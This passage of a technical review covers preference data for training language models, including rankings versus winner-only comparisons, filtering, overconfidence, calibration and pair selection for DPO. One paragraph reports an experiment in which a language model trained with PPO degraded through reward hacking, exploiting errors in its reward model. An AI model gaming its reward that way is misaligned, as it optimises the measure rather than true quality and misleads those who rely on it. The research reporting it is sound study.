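| 9 | 0.89 | 6.17 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 12.62 | 13.5 |

The information from the winner alone stays below 1, however many responses it beats. Two separate judgments, one between A and B and one between C and D, therefore carry more in total (1.0) than the winner of all four. A full ranking of four carries 1.92, less than the 3.0 from six separate judgments, because its six pairs overlap.

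We can infer little from these totals about the middle of the ranking. Recording the best and worst of four equally good responses, and that the other two finished in between, captures 1.79, or 93% of the full ranking's information. Ordering the middle two adds only the remaining 7%. A pipeline that keeps just the best–worst pair retains less than 93%, because it deletes the other two responses and the fact that they finished in between.

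The answer changes when the responses differ in quality. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same four responses, whose true scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that each gap between neighbors is 1. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the estimated gaps have the following approximate standard errors.

| Gap | Winner alone | Full ranking | Extra annotators needed with winners alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.4 times as many |
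| B–C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.9 times as many |
| C–D | 0.65 | 0.22 | 9.1 times as many |

A full ranking measures all three gaps about equally well. The winner alone measures the top gap nearly as well but the lower two much less well, because C and D rarely win.

All these figures assume that the Plackett-Luce model is correct and that annotators rank honestly and independently, with as much care over the last choice as the first. They also assume that many people judge the same responses, which is rare in language model training. The ratios are therefore more useful as a guide to direction and rough size than as a forecast of training results.

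### How many judgments a ranking saves

Theorems about ranking large collections agree with the calculation. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* studies how many rounds an algorithm needs to rank n items approximately when it can choose which subset to show the judge each time. Larger subsets bring essentially no improvement over pairs if the judge names only the best item in each, but the number of rounds falls by a factor of m if the judge ranks the top m items.

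Rankings help more than winners even when the aim is only to identify the best few items. *Optimal Sample Complexity of M-wise Data for Top-K Ranking* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proves that when judges sort m items at a time, the number of lists needed falls in proportion to 1/m, so a quarter as many lists are needed with eight items each as with two. Experiments on synthetic data confirmed this rate.

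Nguyen (2022), in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data*, studied judges who pick only a favorite from each group. The number of judgments needed scales as 1 + 1/(m − 1), where m is the group size. This term falls from 2 for pairs to 1.33 for groups of four and 1.14 for groups of eight, and never goes below 1, so most of the benefit comes from the first few increases in group size. In simulations with 50 items, larger groups improved accuracy, but by less each time. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) reports that even when an algorithm chooses the groups as it goes, picking favorites from larger groups beats pairs significantly only on some problems.

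These theorems cover the number of judgments but not the effort each one takes. Sorting eight responses takes longer than choosing between two, so working time falls by less than the number of lists does.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), provides the best theoretical case for winner-based data. They show that with n judgments of d items, the squared error in the scores is at best proportional to d²/n, whether judges compare two items or pick the best of a small group. The size of the group affects only the constant factor. They also find that comparing every item with one central item gives the same rate as comparing all pairs.

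In the theorem behind that second result, the central item is fixed in advance and sometimes loses. Those losses help to rank the other items, and filtered data lack them, so the result is not evidence for pairing the winner with each loser. Constant factors also matter, such as the 2.6 and 6.9 in the table above, and a result about rates leaves them out.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A developer can use full rankings without a special loss by splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did. This is called rank breaking. It is a statistical shortcut because it treats overlapping pairs as if they were separate judgments.

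Splitting rankings into pairs loses little accuracy compared with fitting the Plackett-Luce model to them directly. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) consider m people who each rank k items from a collection of n. Any method needs the total number of placements, mk, to be at least proportional to n. With randomly assigned items, n log n placements are enough for either approach. Han and Xu also prove that the scores estimated from all the pairs converge to the true scores.

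Throwing away most of the pairs reduces accuracy more. Hajek and colleagues simulated rankings of 1,024 items and split them into shorter and shorter lists, ending with non-overlapping pairs. The squared error rose roughly fourfold when all the items were equally good and sixfold when their scores varied. The information formula also predicts a fourfold rise, because a long ranking carries nearly one unit of information per item, while a pair carries a quarter of a unit per item.

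In practice, splitting rankings into pairs may work better than using the Plackett-Luce loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings make learning more efficient, but got better empirical results by splitting the same rankings into pairs. It also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that the Plackett-Luce model is less fragile than Bradley-Terry when preferences are nearly certain. The choice of loss is therefore unsettled, but either one can use the middle of the ranking if the developer has kept it.

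### Listwise training of language models

Listwise methods train a language model on several responses to a prompt at once. Early ones such as PRO and LiPO borrowed their losses from research on search engines. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, extend DPO in a simple way. They compute the usual DPO score for every candidate and turn the scores into shares that add up to 1:

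share(y) = e^score(y) / sum of e^score over all candidates

Training then moves these shares toward target shares by minimizing the loss −Σ target(y) log share(y). The shares have the same formula as the probabilities for the judge's choice of a winner in the Plackett-Luce model. If the winner's target share is 1, the loss reduces to the winner-only factor. If the targets are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, the model also learns how far B is above C. The method therefore learns about the middle of the ranking from graded targets rather than from a series of further choices.

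Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback, which rates each response on several criteria. The average score on six benchmarks rose in every case:

| Model | DPO | Listwise DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3-8B | 58.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.5 | 61.5 |

Some of the gain comes from combining criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. When Sun and colleagues used one criterion at a time on the smallest model, the average was 45.5 to 45.8, so the listwise targets alone account for roughly three quarters of the improvement over DPO. Most of that came from ARC, a test of science questions, where accuracy rose from 40% to about 49%. Accuracy fell by about one point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

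These benchmarks test whether a model picks the correct answer, not whether it can order two mediocre ones. Listwise DPO also changes several parts of ordinary DPO at once. It uses more responses per prompt, graded targets instead of a winner and loser, and a different loss.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, come closer to separating these causes. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and labeled the top eight positive and the bottom eight negative. They then discarded the scores, so the model being trained received no information about the order within each half. All four of the losses they tested that use the whole group did better than both DPO on one random pair and fine-tuning on the positive responses alone.

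The order within each half was missing, so it can't explain the gain. The all-pairs loss did use middling responses, however, since its 64 pairs, out of a possible 120, include the eighth-best response against the ninth-best. A full ranking might have added something, but training on two coarse levels was enough to beat training on a single pair.

The comparison used the same prompts but different amounts of data, since the group losses used 16 responses per prompt and DPO used two. DPO's random pair is also a weak baseline. Leng and colleagues describe pairing the best response with the worst as a stronger one, and report it separately. They also found that group training could collapse without an added term that keeps the positive responses likely, so the details of the loss matter too.

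### When the middle is not really ordered

A full ranking can do harm if it orders responses that are equally good. Several solutions to a math problem may all be correct, but a strict ranking would still place one of them first. Training on that ranking would then teach the model to prefer some responses over others of the same quality.

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called GraphDPO, which sorts responses into levels and trains the model to prefer each response to everything on the levels below. If every response has its own level, each term in the loss is one of the Plackett-Luce choices. No term compares tied responses with one another. GraphDPO beat both pairwise and listwise methods on two sets of math problems and one of programming tasks. That supports using several levels where they exist, as when programs pass different shares of their tests.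 Where answers are only correct or incorrect, there are no intermediate levels to learn, so any gain more likely comes from avoiding false distinctions. Some runs can also add a verified solution at the top, which gives the model further information. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also trains on partial orders, and treats all the specified comparisons in a group as one joint event.

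*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues more generally against comparisons between middling options. It trains models to choose among several reasoning strategies, and notes that the share of pairs that include the best strategy shrinks as more are added. A middling strategy wins some comparisons and loses others, so its net signal is noisy. Training therefore begins by pairing the best strategy with each of the others.

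This makes sense when the number of pairs is fixed and the only goal is to find the best strategy. It is a weaker argument for deleting comparisons the developer already has. A mixture of wins and losses places a strategy in the middle, and if the labelers are honest, the extra pairs improve the estimates even at the top. In the earlier example, the full ranking gave a slightly better estimate of the gap between A and B than the winners alone did.

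### Can annotators rank the middle?

Human rankings may not meet the assumption that annotators take equal care throughout. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information than pairs but burden annotators more. Shah and colleagues expect judgments to become noisier as the number of options grows. They cite psychological research that advises against asking people to compare more than seven, though InstructGPT's contractors sometimes ranked nine.

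Suppose annotators choose the winner carefully and then, being tired, put the other three responses in random order. If responses A, B, C and D have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, B would finish above C in 57% of the rankings instead of 73%. The estimated order would still be right, but the apparent gap between B and C would shrink from 1 to 0.3. Using only the winners would avoid this bias, but measuring the gap precisely would take many more judgments. If tired annotators instead used a shortcut, such as favoring longer responses, the middle responses could end up in the wrong order.

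How often this happens is an open question. The natural way to measure it would be to break down annotator agreement by position in the ranking, but InstructGPT's overall agreement rate doesn't separate the top from the middle.

Fatigue isn't an issue when a reward model does the scoring, as in GroupDPO. The reward model has to score every candidate to find the best one, so the full ranking requires no extra scoring. Its scores for middling responses can still be wrong, and a model trained on the full ranking would learn those errors too.

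## Does filtering make models overconfident?

Filtering probably does make models overconfident, because it removes comparisons in which the weaker response won, and those comparisons keep the learned gaps between responses small. In an idealized case, the overconfidence can be calculated exactly and corrected by dividing every score by a constant, but real data rarely fit that case. Without a direct test of dominance filtering, the closest evidence comes from comparing soft labels with majority labels. Most of those results, though not all, suggest overconfidence.

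### Undefeated responses have infinite scores

If A wins every comparison, no finite gap between A and B fits best. But if B wins one comparison in ten, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 and rises as the gap widens further.

In general, the best-fitting scores are finite only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) traces this rule to a 1957 paper by Ford. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the example most relevant here: an item that wins all its comparisons has an infinite best-fitting score.

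*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) restates the rule as a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The scores are finite only if the arrows give a route from every item to every other. No arrow points to an undefeated item, so no route reaches it and the scores cannot all be finite.

A strict dominance filter therefore keeps only groups that violate Ford's condition. Suppose a judge compares every pair in a group of four once, with some noise. If the results satisfy the condition, every response has lost at least once, and the filter discards the group because it requires an undefeated response.

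Butler and Whelan also work out what the best fit predicts for each pair. The probability that the first item beats the second lies strictly between 0 and 1 if routes run both ways, and equals 1 if a route runs only from the first to the second. If no route connects them, any probability fits equally well. So if A always beats B, C and D in the data, the best fit gives A a probability of 1 of beating each of them but, as in the earlier example, leaves B and C unranked.

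A complete ranking without errors has a similar problem. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats D, the probabilities for all six pairs go to 100%. Keeping the middle comparisons therefore protects against overconfidence only if the lower-ranked option wins some of them.

Real reward models give finite scores, partly because they compute the scores from the text. If a response much like A lost on another prompt, that loss holds A's score down. Otherwise, a cap on the scores or the end of training determines the gap between them. Butler and Whelan note that when no finite solution exists, the usual fitting procedures tend to run until they reach their iteration limit. Bong and Rinaldo point out that capping the scores guarantees a finite solution, but that choosing the cap requires knowing in advance how far apart the items are.

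### DPO loses its restraint

Both DPO and reinforcement learning keep a language model close to its starting version, and the constant β sets how strongly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint weakens as preferences look more certain. If the score gap between two responses is d, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds between them by e^(d/β).

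Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and 80% of people prefer the first. The gap between their rewards is log 4, or 1.39. With β at 1, the trained model gives the first response 80% of the time. Doubling β reduces this to 67%. If everyone prefers the first response, the gap is infinite and the trained model never gives the second, whatever β is.

With few judgments, an 80% preference can easily look like a 100% one. If 80% of annotators prefer a response, three randomly chosen annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. A consensus filter makes every surviving pair look like a 100% preference.

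Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object to the log-odds scale. On that scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 95% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 84%.

They suggest that a separate reward model gives some protection. Its ideal scores would also be infinite, but in practice training stops well short of them, and this underfitting keeps the language model closer to its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The argument is mainly theoretical, and their experiments use small artificial problems. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. It shows that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, and that a large β introduces a bias of its own.

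Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative called IPO, which gives every pair a finite target. If a share p of people prefers the first of two responses, the target change in the log-odds is (2p − 1)/(2β). With β at 1, that is 0.40 when p is 90%, 0.49 when it is 99% and 0.50 when it is 100%. DPO's corresponding targets are 2.2, 4.6 and infinity.

IPO limits the damage from filtered labels, but it can't recover the missing vote shares. If two pairs each appear once with a unanimous label, both have a target of 0.50, even if 60% of people would agree with the first label and 99% with the second. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses, so each response's probability can still drift from its starting value.

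### How much a filter inflates confidence

The effect of a unanimity filter is easy to calculate. Suppose a share p of people prefers A to B, and a developer keeps the pair only if k independently chosen annotators agree. All of them choose A with probability p^k, and all choose B with probability (1 − p)^k. Among the surviving labels, the share that favors A is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The filter changes the odds in favor of A from p/(1 − p) to (p/(1 − p))^k, which multiplies the log-odds by k. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the gap between the two scores, so every gap becomes k times as large. The table shows the result for three annotators.

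| People who prefer A | Pairs kept | Kept labels that favor A | Majority labels that favor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% | 65% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% | 78% |
| 80% | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 97% |

Taking a majority vote also exaggerates preferences, but less. With three annotators it multiplies the log-odds by about 1.5, and it keeps every pair.

When people are evenly split, a quarter of the pairs pass the filter. Their labels are random, though each one looks unanimous. If the data contain many similar pairs, the labels balance out and the model learns that the odds are even. Otherwise, the model may learn each label as a firm preference.

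In the ideal case, where preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is plenty of data, the filter doesn't change the order of the responses, and dividing every score by k restores the correct probabilities.

Dominance filtering can also inflate gaps, but less evenly. Suppose A, B, C and D have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a judge compares every pair once, with Bradley-Terry noise. The developer keeps the group only if one response wins all three of its comparisons, then pairs that response with each of the other three. If this is repeated many times with the same four responses, each response's learned score is the logarithm of its chance of winning all three comparisons.

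| Pair | True gap | True chance that the better response wins | Gap after filtering | Chance after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 73% | 1.26 | 78% |
| B–C | 1 | 73% | 2.00 | 88% |
| C–D | 1 | 73% | 2.74 | 94% |

The order is still correct, but dividing every gap by the same number would not restore the gaps. The gap between two responses grows because the better one is also more likely to beat all the others in the group. As a rule of thumb, the gap is multiplied by one plus the number of other responses that each of the two would lose to on average. B and C would each lose to about one of the other two, so their gap doubles. In a group of nine with the same spacing, the gap between neighbors in the middle would be multiplied by four or five.

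The inflation depends on how the judge picks the winner. If the judge instead picks a favorite from all four responses at once, according to the Plackett-Luce model, pairing the favorite with each loser gives gaps of exactly 1. If a reward model picks the winner from fixed scores, the same response wins every time and the best-fitting gaps are infinite. Many current pipelines use a reward model this way, so a developer can't tell how overconfident the result will be just from knowing that the data contain only winners and losers.

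### When dividing by a constant fails

A dataset in which the number of annotators varies has no single k. This is a smaller problem if the number varies at random. When half the pairs need two annotators to agree and half need five, filtering multiplies the log-odds by 2.3 for a 60% preference and 2.2 for a 90% one, so dividing by one number nearly corrects both. A single divisor works badly if the number of annotators depends on the topic. If five specialists judge each medical answer and one person judges each joke, filtering makes the log-odds five times as large for medical answers and leaves them unchanged for jokes.

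The formula also assumes that annotators make errors independently, but language models acting as judges may share biases. Three judges that always agree are equivalent to one, so requiring them to be unanimous removes no data and the multiplier is 1. For a real panel of three, the multiplier probably lies between 1 and 3.

Sparse data make the overconfidence worse. The factor of k appears only when the data contain enough similar pairs to include some of the rare surviving upsets. If the data contain no upsets, the best-fitting gap is infinite again.

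The repair can fail completely when people have different values, because filtering may then change the order of the answers as well as the gaps between them. Suppose 60% of people want brief answers and 40% want thorough ones. The candidates are a brief answer, a thorough answer, and a thorough answer with a mistake. The 60% rank them in that order, while the 40% rank the thorough answer first, the flawed one second and the brief one last.

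With equal numbers of votes on every pair, Bradley-Terry training ranks the thorough answer first. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which three annotators agree, the brief answer ranks first. The brief answer's share of the labels against each rival rises from 60% to 77%, whereas the thorough answer already won every vote against the flawed one, so its share there can't rise. Either ranking is defensible, but dividing the scores by three doesn't convert one into the other, because it leaves their order unchanged.

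A developer who doesn't know the right divisor can estimate it from fresh judgments. The standard method, Platt scaling, converts a margin into a probability with

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × margin + b))

and chooses a and b to fit held-out results. Setting a to 1/k and b to 0 would reverse the ideal unanimity filter. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used this method on a reward model that they had trained on 186,000 examples of user feedback from real conversations. They fitted a and b on half of a benchmark and tested calibration on the other half. Larger margins went with higher accuracy, as they should.

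This kind of rescaling corrects an overall exaggeration, but not gaps that filtering has stretched by different amounts, like those in the four-response example. The fresh judgments need to include close and disputed pairs, or the estimate will have the same bias as the filter.

### Soft labels against majority labels

The most relevant experiment is in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026). They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same pairs with either soft labels or majority labels. Three of their four datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, contain several human judgments per pair. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten existing reward models.

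They tested the results on RewardBench, where one response is usually clearly better, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. Besides accuracy, they reported the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) and the cross-entropy (the loss that Bradley-Terry training uses). Lower is better for both. A model that always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a cross-entropy of 0.69.

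Each cell in the table gives the result for soft labels, then for majority labels. The sizes are the parameter counts, in billions, of the Llama models from which training started.

| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy (%) | RewardBench Brier score | RewardBench cross-entropy | PPE-P accuracy (%) | PPE-P Brier score | PPE-P cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 / 58.6 | 0.264 / 0.310 | 0.73 / 1.13 | 55.6 / 56.2 | 0.248 / 0.288 | 0.70 / 0.89 |
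| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 / 73.5 | 0.204 / 0.198 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 57.3 / 57.4 | 0.241 / 0.241 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 / 64.8 | 0.222 / 0.252 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 59.0 / 59.0 | 0.276 / 0.291 | 0.88 / 1.00 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 / 68.6 | 0.239 / 0.270 | 0.72 / 1.28 | 57.5 / 58.5 | 0.262 / 0.310 | 0.76 / 1.23 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 / 69.0 | 0.203 / 0.244 | 0.58 / 0.90 | 60.4 / 59.9 | 0.234 / 0.275 | 0.66 / 0.91 |
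| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 / 85.1 | 0.130 / 0.141 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 60.4 / 60.0 | 0.248 / 0.235 | 0.73 / 0.67 |

The human preference results are the clearest sign of overconfidence. Switching to majority labels changed accuracy by one point at most but made cross-entropy considerably worse on three of the four datasets. Models trained on majority labels from those three had worse cross-entropy than a constant answer of 50%, because they were much too sure of their choices. Fang and colleagues also found that majority labels produced larger margins, as the theory predicts.

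HelpSteer2 is the exception. Majority labels made almost no difference to the small model's probabilities on human preferences but improved those of the large model. It is unclear why this dataset differs.

Training on majority labels instead of soft labels sometimes improved accuracy on RewardBench. With MultiPref, the small model's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 58.6%, but 44.7% is below chance, so the soft-label model had failed to learn the task. The 3-billion-parameter model gives a better comparison. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.9%, and its Brier score improved from 0.209 to 0.194. On human preferences, the same switch lowered its accuracy from 59.3% to 57.1% and worsened its Brier score from 0.236 to 0.295. Extra confidence does little harm on a test with clear answers, and can even help. At 8 billion parameters, however, soft labels did better on RewardBench.

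Soft labels do not guarantee good calibration either. The small model trained on HelpSteer3's soft labels had a cross-entropy of 0.88 on human preferences, which is also worse than always answering 50%.

Fang and colleagues then used their MultiPref reward models to train a 1-billion-parameter language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured the quality of its responses with a larger reward model. With the reward model trained on majority labels, the responses soon got worse by this measure. The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking, meaning that the language model learned to exploit errors in the reward model it was trained with. The responses did not decline with the reward model trained on soft labels.

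The same two reward models did about equally well when used only to choose the best of up to 64 responses. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, whereas PPO also uses their size, so exaggerated gaps between scores are a plausible cause of the degradation during PPO. They can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model of a different design, described below, also degraded. The experiment covers only one dataset and one small language model.

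All of this evidence about filtering is indirect, because majority labeling keeps every pair except exact ties, which Fang and colleagues removed in both conditions. A unanimity filter inflates the log-odds more and also removes most close pairs. It probably affects calibration in the same direction, but these results don't show by how much.

### Separating disagreement from a narrow gap

Even with soft labels, a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. Fang and colleagues tried to improve on this by giving each response two numbers, a mean score r and a standard deviation s that represents how much people's opinions of it vary. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is then

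Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% preference could now reflect either two similar responses or one response that is better on average but divides people.

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Models of this kind, called Gaussian reward models, did about as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry models in most of the tests, but one Gaussian model also degraded during PPO.

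The researchers' solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors. One records whether the response is above a low quality threshold, and the other whether it is above a high one. Together they sort responses into bad, normal and good. If t₁ and t₂ are the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the chances of passing them, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁

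Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 84% of people would place a response above the lower threshold and 16% above the higher one. The z-values are then 1 and −1, so the response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A second response with figures of 69% and 31% would also have a mean of 0, but its standard deviation would be 2 because people disagree more about how good it is.

In a simulation with known answers, the two-anchor method recovered both numbers. On real data, it improved the 8-billion-parameter MultiPref model's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.6% to between 80.7% and 83.1%, depending on the source of the anchors. Its Brier score fell from 0.203 to between 0.151 and 0.164. Accuracy on human preferences rose much less, from 60.4% to at most 61.3%. The method stayed stable during PPO.

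Part of the improvement may come from a better teacher. An existing reward model or a large language model supplied the anchors, and the reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench on its own. The reward model gives each response one fixed score, so its anchors contain no direct record of human disagreement. The results show that coarse labels of absolute quality help, but they don't establish that the model has learned which responses people disagree about.

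### How well calibrated are current reward models?

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by their stated probability, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. For preference pairs, *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair in both orders, since a 70% chance for A implies a 30% chance for B. It compared methods for estimating uncertainty and found that a reward model's size and starting point mattered most, so a fair test of filtering would have to keep both the same.

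Published calibration errors vary widely. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the error on RewardBench was 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, 10.6% for a model trained to predict a probability for each quality level, and 5.2% with an additional training method. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then 91%. These are errors in the probabilities that a response is bad, normal or good, so they are not directly comparable with errors in pairwise probabilities.

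*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of the models on RewardBench 2, which asks a reward model to pick the best of four responses. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. The link was strong, though it was weakest for math and for following precise instructions. The paper suggests that in these areas a small error can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

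This test measures calibration only for the winner. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated about first place but not about pairs, or about pairs but not about first place. The example with brief and thorough answers shows how training on winners could produce the first case. The brief answer is the first choice of 60% of people, the thorough one of 40% and the flawed one of nobody. A Plackett-Luce model that matched these figures would be perfectly calibrated about first place. It would also give the brief answer a 100% chance of beating the flawed one, although 40% of people prefer the flawed answer to the brief one.

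Agreement between human judges limits how confident a model should be. Liu and colleagues filtered their large dataset by agreement between reward models, and people agreed with the labels on 86% of the pairs kept. When a single older reward model was the filter, people agreed on 69%. The stricter filter produced better labels, but a model that learned to be 99% sure of them would still be overconfident.

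People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged some pairs again after three days. They chose the same response in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" (equivalent to 34 of 46), but in only 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better" (17 of 29). These samples are small. The paper then used only the "much better" pairs to test reward models. That makes the test more reliable, but a model could be badly overconfident about slight preferences without losing any points.

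## Does dropping close pairs help or harm training?

Dropping close or difficult pairs usually raises a model's win rate on chat benchmarks, in one case by 12 percentage points. But these filters also remove wrongly labeled pairs, which seem to do more of the harm than close pairs do. One group also got good results by keeping only the pairs with the smallest gaps.

None of the experiments directly tests dominance filtering. They select pairs by margin, whereas dominance filtering selects by rank. Most also start from datasets with one pair per prompt, usually a high-scoring response and a lower-scoring one, so comparisons between middling responses were mostly missing before filtering began.

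### The case for dropping them

Close pairs have unreliable labels, so each one gives a reward model little information. Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model starts by scoring both items in a pair equally. The label is right 95% of the time for a pair with a true gap of 3, but only 55% of the time for a pair with a gap of 0.2. At first, every label pushes the two scores apart equally hard, but wrong labels push them in the wrong direction. On average, the push in the right direction is therefore nine times as large for the pair with the larger gap.

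Random label errors also make learned gaps too small. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a true gap of 2 looks like a gap of 1.4. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calls this parameter shrinkage and proposes offsetting it by selecting pairs with large margins, which inflates the gaps. But the inflation may not match the shrinkage, and too much of it causes overconfidence.

Their method, BeeS, measures each pair's margin in two ways. An existing reward model supplies an external margin. A small language model, trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, supplies an implicit margin, which is the change in log-probability that DPO treats as a score. The two margins turned out to be only weakly correlated. BeeS converts each one to a number between 0 and 1 and combines them as

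p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Two values of 0.9 give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so one low margin is enough to lower a pair's rank.

Deng and colleagues compared selection rules by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs at a time. The table gives the win rates in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. A negative margin means the scorer rated the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

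| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
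| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on close pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs in every case, but only by 3 to 10 points. Training on pairs with negative margins, where a scorer rates the rejected response above the chosen one, gave results worse by roughly 15 to 57 points. Most of the harm therefore comes from negative-margin pairs, and a filter that removes everything below some margin removes both kinds.

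The table also shows why a random subset is a better baseline than the full dataset. On two of the three datasets, 2,000 random pairs beat the full data, so a filtered subset can beat the full data even if its pairs aren't especially good.

BeeS passes this stricter test. In a larger experiment, Deng and colleagues kept 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on them. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. BeeS beat random selection by 5 to 10 points and the full dataset by 1 to 4 on length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

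More filtering improved training even on pairs of best and worst responses. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on pairs made from its own responses, keeping only 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round raised the final win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%. One reward model had chosen those pairs for their wide margins, but a second reward model of similar quality rated many of them as close.

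### How wide should the gap be?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of gap width in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses, scored them with a reward model and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings of these positions and trained four language models separately on each dataset.

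Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one that was two below it usually gave the best results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.23% for the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five samples. The win rate fell to 34.63% when the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean.

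Training on close pairs still raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score above its initial 23.75%. None of the 21 pairings made any of the four models worse.

Xiao and colleagues sampled 400 responses per prompt and paired the best one, always as the chosen response, with different rejected responses. The table shows that the widest gap between the two did not give the best results.

| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
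|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

Pairing the best response with an average one worked almost as well as pairing it with a poor one, even though the score gap was about 40% narrower if the scores follow a normal distribution. Using the very worst response instead did about as badly as using one from well above the mean. Pairs of best and worst responses also produced the lowest training loss, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. A model can learn to separate these outliers without learning anything that applies to ordinary responses.

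For general use, Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones. They use the worst of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution it falls about 1.2 standard deviations below on average. This probably matters little, since the results in the table barely change between the mean and two standard deviations below it.

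Developers who pair winners with losers should therefore avoid using the worst loser from a large batch. The experiment doesn't show whether they should also keep comparisons between middling responses, because every dataset had only one pair per prompt. The researchers compared different kinds of pairs but didn't test adding middling pairs to winner-based ones.

### Good results from the closest pairs

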